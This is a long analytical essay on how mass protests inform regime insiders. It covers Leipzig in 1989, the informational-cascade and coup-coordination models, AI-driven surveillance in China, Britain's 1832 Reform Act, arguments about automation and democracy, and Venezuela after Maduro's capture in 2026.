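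Many people expected a massacre on Monday 9 October. The party had publicly supported the killings around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June. *The Fall of the Wall* (Bahrmann and Links, 1999) describes how Leipzig's hospitals cleared whole wards and prepared extra blood. Kurt Masur, the conductor of the city's orchestra, joined three local party secretaries and others in appealing for calm on local radio.

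By the usual count, about 70,000 people marched, and some 8,000 security personnel were waiting for them. The city's police chief suggested a retreat. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989* recounts that Honecker could not be reached by phone, so the acting head of the Leipzig party himself revoked the order to intervene. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m.

Krenz's part in this is disputed. The head of a small allied party told West German television that Honecker had wanted to send the army to Leipzig and that Krenz had blocked him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Honecker Plans to Use Army in Crisis Told*. Krenz's supporters also credited him with preventing a police attack on the night of the march. Masur replied that Krenz gave his instructions only after the march had started, and party officials confirmed this.

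### How Honecker fell

The Politburo met on 10 and 11 October but had no clear majority for reform. It issued a cautious statement despite Honecker's objections, and one member later called the statement oil on the fire. Bahrmann and Links count 120,000 marchers in Leipzig on 16 October. That day, Harry Tisch, the head of the official trade union, told a journalist that reports of a power struggle in the Politburo were the work of lying Western media.

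The next morning the prime minister, Willi Stoph, proposed removing Honecker, and Tisch supported him. According to notes taken by the state planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, *Persönliche Aufzeichnungen über die Sitzung des SED-Politbüros am 17. Oktober 1989*, speaker after speaker agreed, including Günter Mittag, who lost his own post in the same purge. Erich Mielke, the 81-year-old head of the Stasi secret police, said they couldn't start shooting with tanks. Honecker said he would never have expected it from some of the comrades who spoke. On 18 October the party's Central Committee replaced him with Krenz in about 16 minutes.

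Der Spiegel's *Egon Krenz — a reformer?* (1989) reported that Mielke and others had decided on 12 October that Honecker had to go, but had set no date until the crowd of 16 October made them act. A party member told the magazine that Honecker would probably have survived without the "power of the street". Honecker was also ill, people were still leaving the country, and Gorbachev had lost patience with him. These problems contributed to his fall, but the marches probably explain why the Politburo moved that week.

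Krenz was a softliner only in the weakest sense. He had defended the Beijing massacre, and he wanted to save the party's rule by changing its leader. The demonstrators had never marched for him, so he owed them nothing, but they also kept marching after he became leader. By 6 December he had lost the party leadership and the post of head of state.

### Why the surprise mattered

Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist, explained the marches in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994). Each East German knew how the regime had treated them, but not how many others felt the same. Joining a march was risky, so each person who turned up gave the rest some evidence of what other people thought. People compared the turnout with what they had expected, revised their view of the regime and decided whether to march the following week.

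In this account, a crowd's political effect depends on how far it exceeds expectations. After a march of 20,000 people on 2 October and a week of beatings, another crowd of 20,000 would have been unsurprising, but 70,000 came, which was a shock. More than 300,000 marched on 6 November, the highest turnout of all, but by then everyone expected an enormous crowd. The effect also depends on who marches. Ordinary, moderate citizens revealed much more by turning out than committed dissidents did, because everyone already knew what the dissidents thought. Lohmann argues that the marches later died away because they had little left to reveal.

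The figure of 70,000 was a guess by four activists, who had to produce a number because journalists were phoning a church office for one. As Opp (2012) recounts in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, one said 50,000, another 90,000, and they settled on the midpoint. Opp and a colleague later measured the area the marchers had filled, which was 41,500 square metres. At three or four people per square metre, that gives between 124,500 and 166,000 marchers.

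A wrong number could still work as a signal, because West German television gave it to the whole country at once and it was clearly far higher than the week before. According to Schürer's notes, Kurt Hager, the party's chief ideologist, cited the same 70,000 at the Politburo meeting on 10 and 11 October. One activist recalled that their press contact wanted a higher figure each Monday, so they gave him one.

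Opp and Lohmann disagreed about why anyone risked protesting. Opp thought protesters overestimated their own influence. Lohmann replied with an example in which nobody does. Ten people would each gain 1 if the regime fell, and it falls if at least three of them revolt. Each person knows only their own cost of joining, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and joins if that cost is below the chance that their joining decides whether the regime falls.

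Three outcomes are then consistent with everyone's expectations: nobody joins, everyone with a cost below 0.036 joins, or everyone with a cost below 0.282 joins. The regime's chance of falling is zero in the first, about 0.5% in the second and about 57% in the third. The people and their grievances are the same in all three, and only their expectations of one another differ.

### Three generals and a crowd

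*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) extended this kind of reasoning to regime insiders. In its model, citizens decide whether to protest against a leader, and insiders decide whether to stage a coup against the same leader. A protest combines what many citizens know about the leader. Because it is public, each insider also knows what the others have just learned from it.

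An example with three generals and invented numbers illustrates Przeworski's counting problem. Each general privately thinks their leader is finished, but they can remove him only if all three join. A general gains 10 from a successful move, loses 30 in a failed one and gets 0 by doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that both colleagues will move, joining is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75%.

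One of the generals has a confidential report showing that the public has turned against the leader. He thinks each of his two colleagues is 70% likely to have seen something similar and to act on it. If they decide independently, the chance that both will act is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. At those odds, joining is worth −10.4 to him, so he stays loyal, and the others reason the same way. A second report would not help much, because he already knows what the public thinks and is unsure only about his colleagues. He could ask them, but one of them might turn him in.

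Now a huge crowd marches through the capital. All three generals watch it, and each knows the others are watching. If this raises a general's confidence in each colleague to 90%, the chance that both will move is 81% and joining is worth +2.4, even if the march taught him nothing new about public opinion.

Casper and Tyson find that insiders "overreact" to protests. They give a protest more weight than its accuracy as a measure of opinion deserves, because it also helps them predict what other insiders will do. Since everyone can see a protest, a weak one can hurt a leader's rival. If police easily scatter a small march, every general can see that the others now have less reason to act against the leader.

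The Politburo was only partly like the generals, because the plotters against Honecker had talked to each other beforehand. The marches may have mattered most to the members whom nobody had approached. They had to choose a side during the meeting on 17 October, knowing that everyone else there had seen the same crowds.

### Protests and coup attempts

Johnson and Thyne tested whether protests encourage coups in *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (2018), using coup attempts around the world from 1951 to 2005. They found strong evidence that protests do, especially when they are nonviolent or near the capital. They suggest that protests also make foreign governments less likely to punish the plotters. Casper and Tyson found a stronger link between protests and coups in countries with free media, where insiders can be surer that their colleagues have seen the same protests.

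Even so, coups are rare. Thyne and Jonathan Powell counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, or roughly one a year for every 20 countries. If a protest doubled a 5% yearly risk, nine regimes in ten would still get through the year without a coup attempt. Signals may also not explain all of the link, because an economic collapse can cause both protests and coup plots.

Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, note that attempts have become rarer over time while their success rate has stayed fairly steady. Regimes may have become stronger, or insiders may have less to gain or find it harder to coordinate. Standard statistical methods do little to distinguish these explanations.

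### What China's government can read

A ruler would like to learn what a protest reveals without anybody else learning it. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) explains that this is difficult because suppressing dissent makes people hide their opinions from the ruler too. So authoritarian governments run private opinion polls and set up petition systems. A youth research institute in Leipzig ran anonymous polls under Honecker, usually with more than 1,000 respondents. Lohmann thinks poll results had a negligible effect on the East German revolution, because most of the public never heard about them.

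China's internet censorship addresses the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) reviews research which found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might lead to collective action. This let the government keep reading complaints while making it harder for people to gather over them. Thousands of people originally did the censoring by hand, and machine learning now does part of it.

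The best-known evidence on whether AI reduces protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues. They matched more than 9,000 reports of unrest in China with almost three million government procurement contracts. After unrest, local governments bought more facial-recognition technology. Places that had bought more of the technology then saw less protest when the weather and other conditions favoured protest. The study covers the 2010s and measures unrest from news reports, so some of the apparent decline could be a decline in reporting.

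Language models have since made it much easier to read what people write. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for training a model to flag sensitive posts, including complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. A month earlier Futian, a district of Shenzhen, had begun using 70 AI agents in its offices. Officials said the software raised the share of residents' complaints sent to the right department from 70% to 95%. A system that can route complaints about unpaid wages can also count how many come from one factory.

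Hotlines partly solve the problem of hidden opinions. People have good reason to report a blocked drain honestly, but much less reason to tell a hotline what they think of the country's leader.

Accounts differ on how far machines have replaced people in this work. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (Friend, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes face-recognition networks, tools that delete posts in real time and software that predicts crime as systems with "no human in the loop". PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* emphasises that China's social control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations. Both can be right, because software may flag people without human input while someone still has to visit them in person.

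### The calibration dilemma

Any system that flags dangerous people needs a threshold. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice of threshold "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". If it is too low, the system sweeps up innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is too high, the system misses real opponents. They argue that better engineering can't remove the problem, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt and officials manipulate the figures.

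Much of the difficulty in identifying would-be protest organisers comes from how rare they are. Suppose a city of 10 million people contains 1,000 who would organise a protest, and a monitoring system looks for them. The table gives invented results for three versions of the system.

| System | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% of everyone else | 900 | 100 | 99,990 |
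| High threshold: catches 40%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 400 | 600 | About 1,000 |
| Much better system: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 990 | 10 | About 1,000 |

With the low threshold, fewer than one in 100 people on the list is an organiser. The high threshold produces a list that police can handle but leaves 600 organisers free to carry on.

The last row suggests that Anastasopoulos and Lian may be too confident, because a good enough system can make both kinds of error small, even though a trade-off always remains. In their favour, a system rarely does as well in use as in testing. They describe Chinese citizens who wear masks, write in coded language and move from public posts to private chats.

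How much a false alarm hurts a regime also depends on what the regime does next. Arresting 100,000 people would cause outrage, while sending each of them a warning message might not. If an officer spent two hours on every name on the longest list, the work would occupy about 100 officers for a year, which a large city could manage. Finishing it within a week would take about 5,000 officers. Lian (2026) adds in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that enforcers can shirk, disobey or defect.

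### The end of zero-covid

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main example is China's "zero-covid" policy, under which local officials enforced lockdowns and other controls for nearly three years. Beijing judged those officials on stability, so they had good reason to be too strict. In November 2022 protests broke out across the country after a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, a city that had long been under restrictions. Demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, so the police had no forbidden words to object to. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation yet. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern "threshold whiplash", in which controls tighten until they provoke a backlash and then suddenly loosen.

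This is better evidence about sweeping controls than about AI used to find dissidents. China's health-code apps gave people a red, yellow or green code for their infection risk, based largely on where they had been, and officials ordered the lockdowns. A more infectious variant was also making the policy unworkable, and the economy was suffering.

An episode in Henan province is closer to political monitoring. In June 2022, officials there assigned red health codes to more than 1,300 people, most of them bank depositors who wanted to protest over frozen savings. The press found out, and the government punished five officials. The depositors still protested in July.

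### Monitoring in place of a crowd

A rival with access to a monitoring system would have something like the general's confidential report. The system's information might be far more accurate than any report Mielke wrote, but the rival would still have to guess what colleagues would do. De Klerk's polls before his referendum had the same limitation.

A ruler who knew people's grievances perfectly could not tell from that alone whether they were about to revolt. In Lohmann's example, the ruler could know exactly how much each of the ten people would lose by joining and still not know whether they expected one another to turn up. Software that reads private messages might pick up some of their expectations, but those expectations can change within hours of a surprising march.

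AI monitoring systems are also trained on data from people who have reason to hide their views. The political scientist Eddie Yang, whose work Crooked Timber discusses, tested AI on data from a Chinese censorship programme. It performed worse where earlier censorship and repression had been heavier, and worse still in crises, when people began to say what they really thought. A system trained on Leipzig's conversations in August 1989 might have missed the change in October.

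The dominant faction will usually own the monitoring system, but the person who runs it may change sides. On 16 October 1989 Mielke sent Krenz a secret report on the public's reaction to the Politburo's statement, warning of spontaneous factory strikes unless something changed quickly. Stasi Mediathek's *Schreiben Mielkes an Krenz* explains that such reports normally went to members of the Politburo too, but that this one went only to the top of the Stasi and to Krenz, to strengthen his position at the next day's meeting. Karpa and colleagues describe the underlying risk that a ruler who silences independent sources comes to depend on security services with plans of their own.

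Mielke's report may have made Krenz more confident, but it could not have reassured him about the members who never received it, whereas every member knew about the marches.

### When a dashboard could go public

Leaking the monitoring dashboard might not prompt regime insiders to act as a protest can. In November 2022 the news site Meduza published a leaked poll that Russia's Federal Protective Service, which guards the president, had commissioned for internal use. It found that 55% of Russians wanted peace talks with Ukraine and 25% wanted to continue the war. No insider is known to have moved against Vladimir Putin as a result. Readers learned little from the leak that published polls had not already shown. Answering a pollster also doesn't commit anyone to act, whereas each person who protested in Leipzig on 9 October 1989 had risked a beating or worse.

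A leak would probably work better if it revealed something that insiders didn't expect and could check for themselves. For example, a minister might log in and find the same figures. It would also help if the data showed what people were doing, such as soldiers failing to report for duty. Otherwise the ruler could dismiss the leak as an AI forgery, and each insider would wonder whether the others believed it.

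A dashboard that every minister sees at the same meeting could be a public signal among them. If the generals saw one together, and it left each of them 90% sure of each colleague, it would work as well as the march did. But a ruler who understood this would not hold the meeting. Software can easily show each minister a different version, and once ministers suspect that, they can't treat their own screen as evidence of what the others know. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that replacing public signals with private ones leaves revolt possible only when conditions are extreme. The model concerns citizens with personalised news feeds, but ministers with personalised briefings would have much the same problem.

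### If the protest never happens

AI monitoring is therefore a poor replacement for a crowd, but it may prevent one from gathering. If police had identified and detained the likely marchers on 8 October, Krenz would still have had Mielke's reports, but the Politburo would not have been shocked by the march the following evening. Even if the public is just as angry, insiders who dislike their leader lose the event from which they would have learned they were not alone.

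Softliners may find signals other than protest. East Germany's refugees were one, because West German television showed them leaving. A collapsing currency is another, since every official can look up the exchange rate.

When a state succeeds in preventing protest, people also stop expecting it, and a few hundred people in a square can then be as startling as 70,000 were in Leipzig. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes how people who copy one another's behaviour stop revealing what they privately know, so that a small piece of new information can reverse what they all do. A city may be quiet because its residents are copying one another in this way. The blank-paper crowds of 2022 were far smaller than Leipzig's, but they were a surprise in a country with some of the world's most extensive surveillance.

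The protests helped change a policy but not the leadership. Xi Jinping had filled the top of the party with his allies at a congress the month before, so there was no obvious counterpart to Krenz among the leaders watching.

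## The threat of revolt: Britain's Reform Act of 1832

Between 1830 and 1832, fear of what crowds might do next helped a reforming British government get the Reform Act through a parliament of landowners. The act gave the vote to many middle-class men and took seats away from decayed towns. The marchers in Leipzig mattered for a different reason, which was what people learned from their numbers.

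Britain had contested elections and a lively press, so it was not a dictatorship. But at most 3% of England's population could vote, and rich patrons in effect chose many members of the House of Commons. Dunwich, a port that had mostly fallen into the sea, had two members for about 33 voters, while Manchester and Birmingham had no members of their own.

Earl Grey, the leader of the Whigs, became prime minister in November 1830. The Whigs were a loose parliamentary faction that had been out of power for most of the previous half-century, and Grey's cabinet consisted mainly of great landowners. The Whigs had favoured limited reform for years, partly because they expected new property-owning voters to support them. Their opponents, the Tories, had a majority in the House of Lords and allies at court. The Tory leader, the Duke of Wellington, had publicly opposed any reform two weeks before his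 government fell. Grey was therefore a softliner in office, but the Lords and King William IV could each block a reform bill.

### From the 1831 election to the Days of May

The first Reform Bill passed its main Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301. In April the government lost a vote on an amendment, and Grey persuaded the king to call an election, which in effect became a referendum on reform. According to *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), by the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, the Whigs and their Radical allies went from 220 to 289 of the 513 English and Welsh seats.

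The new Commons passed a second bill easily, but the Lords rejected it on 8 October by 199 to 158. Riots broke out in Derby and Nottingham, where a crowd burned the castle of the Duke of Newcastle, an opponent of reform. At the end of the month, the arrival of an anti-reform judge in Bristol set off three days of rioting that left much of the city centre in ruins. Estimates of the dead and wounded run as high as 250.

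Political unions, which campaigned for reform, were better organised than the rioters. Thomas Attwood, a banker, had founded the largest union, in Birmingham, to unite middle-class and working-class reformers. One of its meetings drew a reported 150,000 people. Attwood kept the union within the law but boasted that the country could be mobilised in an hour.

A third bill passed its main vote in the Lords in April 1832 by 184 to 175, after some of its opponents, known as the Waverers, decided to compromise. On 7 May the Lords voted to postpone the clauses abolishing seats. Grey asked the king to create at least 50 new peers, enough to outvote the Tories. The king refused, the cabinet resigned, and Wellington tried to form a government.

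During the next ten days, known as the Days of May, the unions held huge meetings and some reformers threatened to stop paying taxes. Placards in London told people to "go for gold" to stop Wellington, and by most accounts savers withdrew more than £1 million from the Bank of England. Wellington had given up by 15 May. Three days later, according to The Peel Web's *The Reform Act Crisis*, the king gave Grey full authority to create peers. Grey never had to use it. UK Parliament's *Reform and the Birmingham connection* says the king wrote to the peers behind Grey's back to warn them of the consequences of another rejection. Most opponents stayed away, and the bill passed on 4 June by 106 to 22.

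### Who gained the vote

*The 1832 Reform Act* (Salmon, 2025) estimates that the reforms added about 314,000 electors across the United Kingdom, raising the share of adult men who could vote from around 11% to 18%. The 18% figure may be a little high. *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (Spychal, 2026) calculates that at most 16.6% of men were on the register in 1847, and probably nearer 15%, because some men qualified in several places. For England alone, estimates of the electorate range from 344,000 to 450,000 before the act and from 620,000 to 800,000 after it.

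Most workers still could not vote, and some who had the vote lost it. Salmon finds that for every three new voters in the boroughs, at least one old voter was struck off. In Maldon, Essex, the electorate fell from over 3,000 to 716. The people whose violence had alarmed the ruling class therefore gained very little from the act.

### How reformers used the threat

On his first day in office, Grey told the Lords that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". Earlier in the same debate, recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1830 vol 1 cc604-18*, he had rejected universal suffrage and promised to suppress rioters "with severity and vigour". Farm labourers were then burning hayricks and smashing threshing machines across southern England, and over the following months the courts hanged 19 of them and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

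Thomas Babington Macaulay, a young Whig, made the argument at greater length in the Commons. In his *Speech On The Reform Bill of 1832, March 2, 1831*, he opposed votes for everyone because he thought they would produce a revolution, and supported the bill as "our best security against a revolution". He believed that the middle class could safely have the vote, and that including them would make it easier to keep everyone else out. He argued that if Parliament waited, its opponents would grow more numerous and better organised, and their demands would rise. He also warned of a "cruel test of military fidelity", in which the government might find that its soldiers would not obey.

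This argument could persuade people who disliked reform. Charles Greville, a well-connected official, wrote in his diary (reproduced by The Peel Web) that he was no fonder of reform than before, but that if the bill was going to pass anyway, it had better pass soon to end the agitation.

The threat of revolt was useful to Grey only if he could also end it. After the Lords rejected the reform bill, he published a letter promising another that would be equally effective. Macaulay told the Commons, in a speech that Litres reproduces, that moderate people might come to want a revolution unless they believed reform was "only deferred". When the Birmingham union planned to organise itself on military lines in November 1831, the government issued a proclamation against such bodies, and the union dropped the plan. Grey had much less influence over the crowds in Bristol, who rioted 11 days after his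 letter appeared.

### Did riots change votes?

The rural disturbances of 1830 and 1831 are known as the Swing riots, after the mythical "Captain Swing" whose name appeared on threatening letters. The labourers mostly wanted higher wages, and few seem to have campaigned for parliamentary reform. Reformers did not choose where the riots took place, so the riots are useful for testing whether fear of disorder won votes for reform.

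For *Democratization under the threat of revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within ten kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared the 1831 election results, allowing for how each place had voted in 1826, who could vote there, what work people did and how much power patrons had. Each extra riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in reformers' share of seats. In the quarter of constituencies with the most riots, that share was 5.2 points higher than in the quarter with the fewest.

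Across England, the reformers' share rose by 13.7 percentage points, from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck say that this estimate explains about half of the increase, but 5.2 points is closer to two-fifths of it.

The riots might still have clustered in places that were turning towards reform for other reasons. Aidt and Franck addressed this by using the fact that the riots started near Sevenoaks, in Kent, and spread along the main roads. A constituency a few days' walk further away had fewer riots, for reasons that probably had little to do with its politics. The estimated effect of a riot was about five times as large when based on walking distance. This estimate holds only if distance from Sevenoaks influenced the vote solely through the riots, which is hard to guarantee because the town is so close to London. In a simpler and more reassuring check, the number of riots near a constituency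 did not predict its results in 1826, 1830 or 1835.

The study cannot show what voters were thinking. A farmer who had seen his neighbour's barn burn may have voted for reform out of fear or because he blamed the Tories for rural poverty. The study also covers only one of five points at which Aidt and Franck think the bill could have failed, and it doesn't explain why the Whigs wanted reform. Aidt and Franck think Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, "but not in 1832".

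In their later study of the one-vote majority in March 1831, Aidt and Franck attribute less to fear. Rural violence had no detectable effect on how the 466 English members voted, perhaps because many of them spent the winter in London. Urban violence seemed to matter when Aidt and Franck looked at violence alone, but once they included petitions and peaceful meetings about reform, only the peaceful activity had a clear effect. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to vote yes.

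The role of fear in May 1832 is harder to measure. The Lords gave way to the threat of new peers, whom the king had agreed to create because nobody else could form a government. Robert Peel, the leading Tory in the Commons, had refused to take office and pass a reform he had spent a year opposing. Fear of an uprising may have discouraged other Tories from serving, but an unwilling House of Commons was also a serious obstacle. The historian E. P. Thompson thought Britain had been "within an ace of revolution". Investors were nervous. Aidt and Franck cite research by Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt showing that the interest rate on British government bonds rose before the act and fell immediately after it.

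### When conceding pays

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson turned the reformers' warning into a general theory in 2000 and 2001. In their theory, a ruling elite facing a temporary danger of revolution could promise higher wages or cheaper bread, but people know that it may break the promise once the danger has passed. The vote is harder to take back, so extending it is a more believable concession.

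Suppose that the elite would lose 20 from reform and 100 from a revolt, and that reform would remove the danger of revolt completely. If *p* is the chance of revolt without reform, an elite that refuses reform loses 100*p* on average, so it is better off conceding when *p* is above 20%. At 30%, a softliner can tell colleagues that they will lose 30 on average if they refuse and only 20 if they reform. If surveillance and automated force cut the chance to 10%, they lose only 10 on average by refusing, and a selfish elite should ignore the softliner's warning.

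The table, which uses invented numbers throughout, shows how the answer depends on the other assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of revolt if the elite refuses | Chance after reform | Cost of refusing | Cost of reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reform satisfies the crowd | 30% | 0% | 30 | 20 |
| Machines make revolt unlikely | 10% | 0% | 10 | 20 |
| Machines make revolt unlikely, but it would cost 250 | 10% | 0% | 25 | 20 |
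| Reform encourages further demands | 30% | 15% | 30 | 35 |

The third row matters because a state that depends on AI may be harder to overthrow but suffer more if rebels succeed. Rebels who captured or wrecked the systems that paid salaries and ran the police could leave the old elite with nothing to recover.

The last row gives the hardliners' case. Lord Falmouth argued in the Lords that the bill was incompatible with the constitution and that its supporters might as well ask openly for a republic (Hansard, *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England*). Both sides cited the French Revolution as evidence. In a December 1831 speech, Macaulay observed that some people blamed the revolution on concessions and others on a stubborn government (excerpted in Quotable Liberal, *Thomas Babington Macaulay on the course of history (1831)*, 2011).

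Hardliners can also choose repression. If, in the example, arrests and extra troops cost 5 and cut the chance of revolt from 30% to 10%, the total expected cost is 15, which is less than the cost of reform. Disorder can make repression more attractive by frightening moderates. In the Peterloo massacre of August 1819, cavalry charged a reform meeting in Manchester and killed at least 15 people, and the Tory government responded with new restrictions on meetings and newspapers. The Bristol riots of 1831 did not have the same effect. That December the Commons backed the new bill by 324 to 162, a larger margin than in July, possibly because the Whigs had shown that they would punish rioters as well as reform Parliament.

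### What AI would have changed in 1832

Repression depended on soldiers whose obedience was in doubt. The Scots Greys, a cavalry regiment, were stationed in Birmingham during the Days of May. Alexander Somerville, a private in the regiment, later recalled that soldiers had written letters saying they would protect property but would not attack a peaceful meeting. An automated force would have attacked one if its owners wanted it to, and Wellington might then have found it easier to recruit ministers.

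AI monitoring would have had a less predictable effect. Nobody in May 1832 knew how many union members owned weapons or would use them, and Attwood had a strong incentive to exaggerate. If the true chance of revolt was 10% but frightened peers put it at 30%, accurate monitoring would have deprived Grey of his best argument. But Wellington thought the pressure for reform was insignificant, so accurate information might have alarmed him. Hardliners who control a monitoring system can at least check a softliner's warnings before acting on them.

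Drones could not have stopped savers from asking for gold, but a modern government can freeze bank accounts. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to truckers' protests in Ottawa. Software could identify and freeze the accounts of thousands of people taking part in a coordinated withdrawal. But this would risk a wider panic among depositors who had no interest in politics.

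### Is democracy a fad?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, extended Acemoglu and Robinson's reasoning to the long-term future in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?* He points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Other trends have lasted that long and then reversed, including the spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

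In Garfinkel's account, industrialisation made elites more willing to share power. Factories are harder to divide up than farmland, so their owners had less to fear from poor voters. Factory owners also benefited from educated workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, governments needed mass armies and unrest could disrupt whole supply chains.

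Garfinkel expects widespread automation to undo both changes. Automated policing would make revolt less threatening, and strikes would lose their force. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy, because most people would depend on welfare payments and could vote to take much more of the owners' income. If automation doubled the cost of reform in the example to 40 and cut the chance of revolt to 10%, the elite would gain by conceding only if a revolt would cost them more than 400.

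Garfinkel acknowledges that the theory leaves out culture and cannot explain many historical cases. He estimated about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, assuming people and states still existed. One reader replied that Garfinkel had not shown how often two-century trends reverse, and that an estimate closer to 50% would be wiser until someone had counted. Garfinkel welcomed the idea of a database of such trends.

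Another possible reply is that AI could make reform cheaper. If it made the elite ten times richer, they might be able to pay everyone a comfortable income with a small share of their wealth. If conceding cost them 5 instead of 20, even a 10% chance of revolt would justify it. This assumes that elites care mainly about money, but many of the peers who opposed Grey were defending their power.

The events of 1832 also suggest that elites sometimes share power for reasons other than fear. The Whigs wanted to include manufacturers and merchants, whose wealth already mattered, and expected to gain support by doing so. A future ruling group might similarly share power with people who own data centres or robots. That would do nothing for people who own neither, just as the Reform Act did nothing for the farm labourers.

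Automation could also weaken concessions that elites have already made, which is a deeper problem for Garfinkel's critics. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory depends on the vote being hard to take back. After 1832, taking the vote away from the new voters would have risked another crisis. A ruler who grants the vote under pressure today might be able to revoke it safely in ten years with a reliable automated army. Citizens who foresee this should demand more than the vote, such as control over how the government uses such an army.

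### Radicals with AI

AI could also make revolt more dangerous by letting small groups do more damage. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In Myanmar, rebels used cheap modified drones to help capture dozens of army posts in late 2023. But their advantage lasted only a couple of years, because the army acquired large numbers of drones and jammers of its own and by 2025 was retaking towns.

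Such a threat would be less useful to a softliner than the one Grey pointed to. The Reform Act worked as a concession because it gave the middle class much of what it wanted and left the more radical reformers without their most powerful partners. A dozen people who can shut down a power grid may have no such partners, and may not care about the vote. If reform reduced the chance of an attack only from 30% to 25%, the elite would lose 20 from the reform and still face an expected loss of 25 from an attack. That total of 45 is more than the 30 they would expect to lose by refusing. Hardliners could reasonably argue for spending money on police instead.

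If a broad movement had AI tools, and its leaders could organise millions of people, defend them against surveillance and persuade them to accept a settlement, a softliner could again offer colleagues a real choice between reform and something worse. The leaders would need enough authority to restrain the members most capable of doing harm, which would be difficult if any of them could launch a serious attack alone.

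## Foreign patrons and business: Venezuela in 2026

Venezuela's rulers faced a threat from abroad, whereas Earl Grey could point to crowds in Birmingham when he warned other landowners against refusing reform. American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took his place knowing that more strikes might follow if she did not cooperate. She has governed since then with the support of a foreign patron but of few voters.

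### How Rodríguez took over

Maduro's movement, known as chavismo after his predecessor Hugo Chávez, has governed Venezuela since 1999. In July 2024 the electoral council declared that Maduro had won re-election with 52% of the vote, but it published no detailed results. The opposition collected tally sheets from more than 80% of polling stations, which showed a clear win for its candidate, Edmundo González. He was standing in for María Corina Machado, the opposition's most popular leader, whom the authorities had barred from running. Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2025. If votes alone had decided who replaced Maduro, she or González would have been the obvious choice.

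Donald Trump announced that the United States would "run" Venezuela for the time being, and said Machado lacked the support and respect to lead it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had judged senior members of Maduro's government, including Rodríguez, best placed to keep order. Machado had millions of voters, but soldiers, police and oil officials were used to taking orders from people like Rodríguez.

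Janetsky and DeBre (2026), in *Who is Delcy Rodríguez, Venezuela's interim president after Maduro's ouster?*, report that Rodríguez had overseen much of the oil economy and the intelligence service, and had strong ties to Republicans in the oil industry and on Wall Street. The Supreme Court, loyal to the ruling party, ordered her to take over on the day of the raid, and the army backed her. Venezuela's constitution requires an election within 30 days when a president is permanently unavailable, but the judges called Maduro's absence temporary. In a temporary absence, the vice-president may stand in for 90 days, which the legislature can extend to six months. The judges did not mention that limit. Six months would have ended in early July, but Rodríguez was still acting president in December.

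She first called the raid an atrocity. On 4 January Trump warned that she would pay "a very big price, probably bigger than Maduro" if she did not comply, and the same day she invited the US government to work with her.

### Rivals in the cabinet and the army

Rodríguez's most dangerous rival was probably Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, who controlled the police and had his own following in the ruling party. American prosecutors had charged him with drug offences, and the United States was offering $25 million for help in arresting him. Reuters reported in January that American officials had warned him he could be their next target unless he helped her keep order. He was still interior minister in September.

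Rodríguez took control of the army in stages. About a month after the raid, General Vladimir Padrino, defence minister since 2014, handed her a sword and a golden baton at a parade. In March she replaced him with Gustavo González López, a former intelligence chief who had run her personal guard since January. A few weeks later she made Padrino minister of agriculture. Without a new post, he might have had reason to plot. DW's *Venezuela* (2026) reported that she filled at least 12 top posts within a few weeks and that no power struggle had broken out by April.

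All this happened while the streets of Caracas were almost silent. In Manila in 1986, by contrast, American pressure had added to the effect of several hundred thousand people in the streets. Phenomenal World's *Bolivarian Twilight* (2026), a critical account from the left, describes one small, timid rally by the ruling party on 4 January. The government's opponents did not gather in large numbers either, although many Venezuelans were glad to see Maduro go.

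### Oil first, elections last

On 7 January, Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, set out a three-step plan for Venezuela. According to The Star's *Rubio says US plan for Venezuela is stability, recovery, then transition* (2026), the United States would stabilise the country, give American oil companies access to it during a recovery, and finally oversee a political transition. The United States also planned to take up to 50 million barrels of Venezuelan oil. IntelliNews' *Rubio unveils three-phase plan for Venezuela* (2026) quotes Rubio as claiming "tremendous control and leverage" over the interim government.

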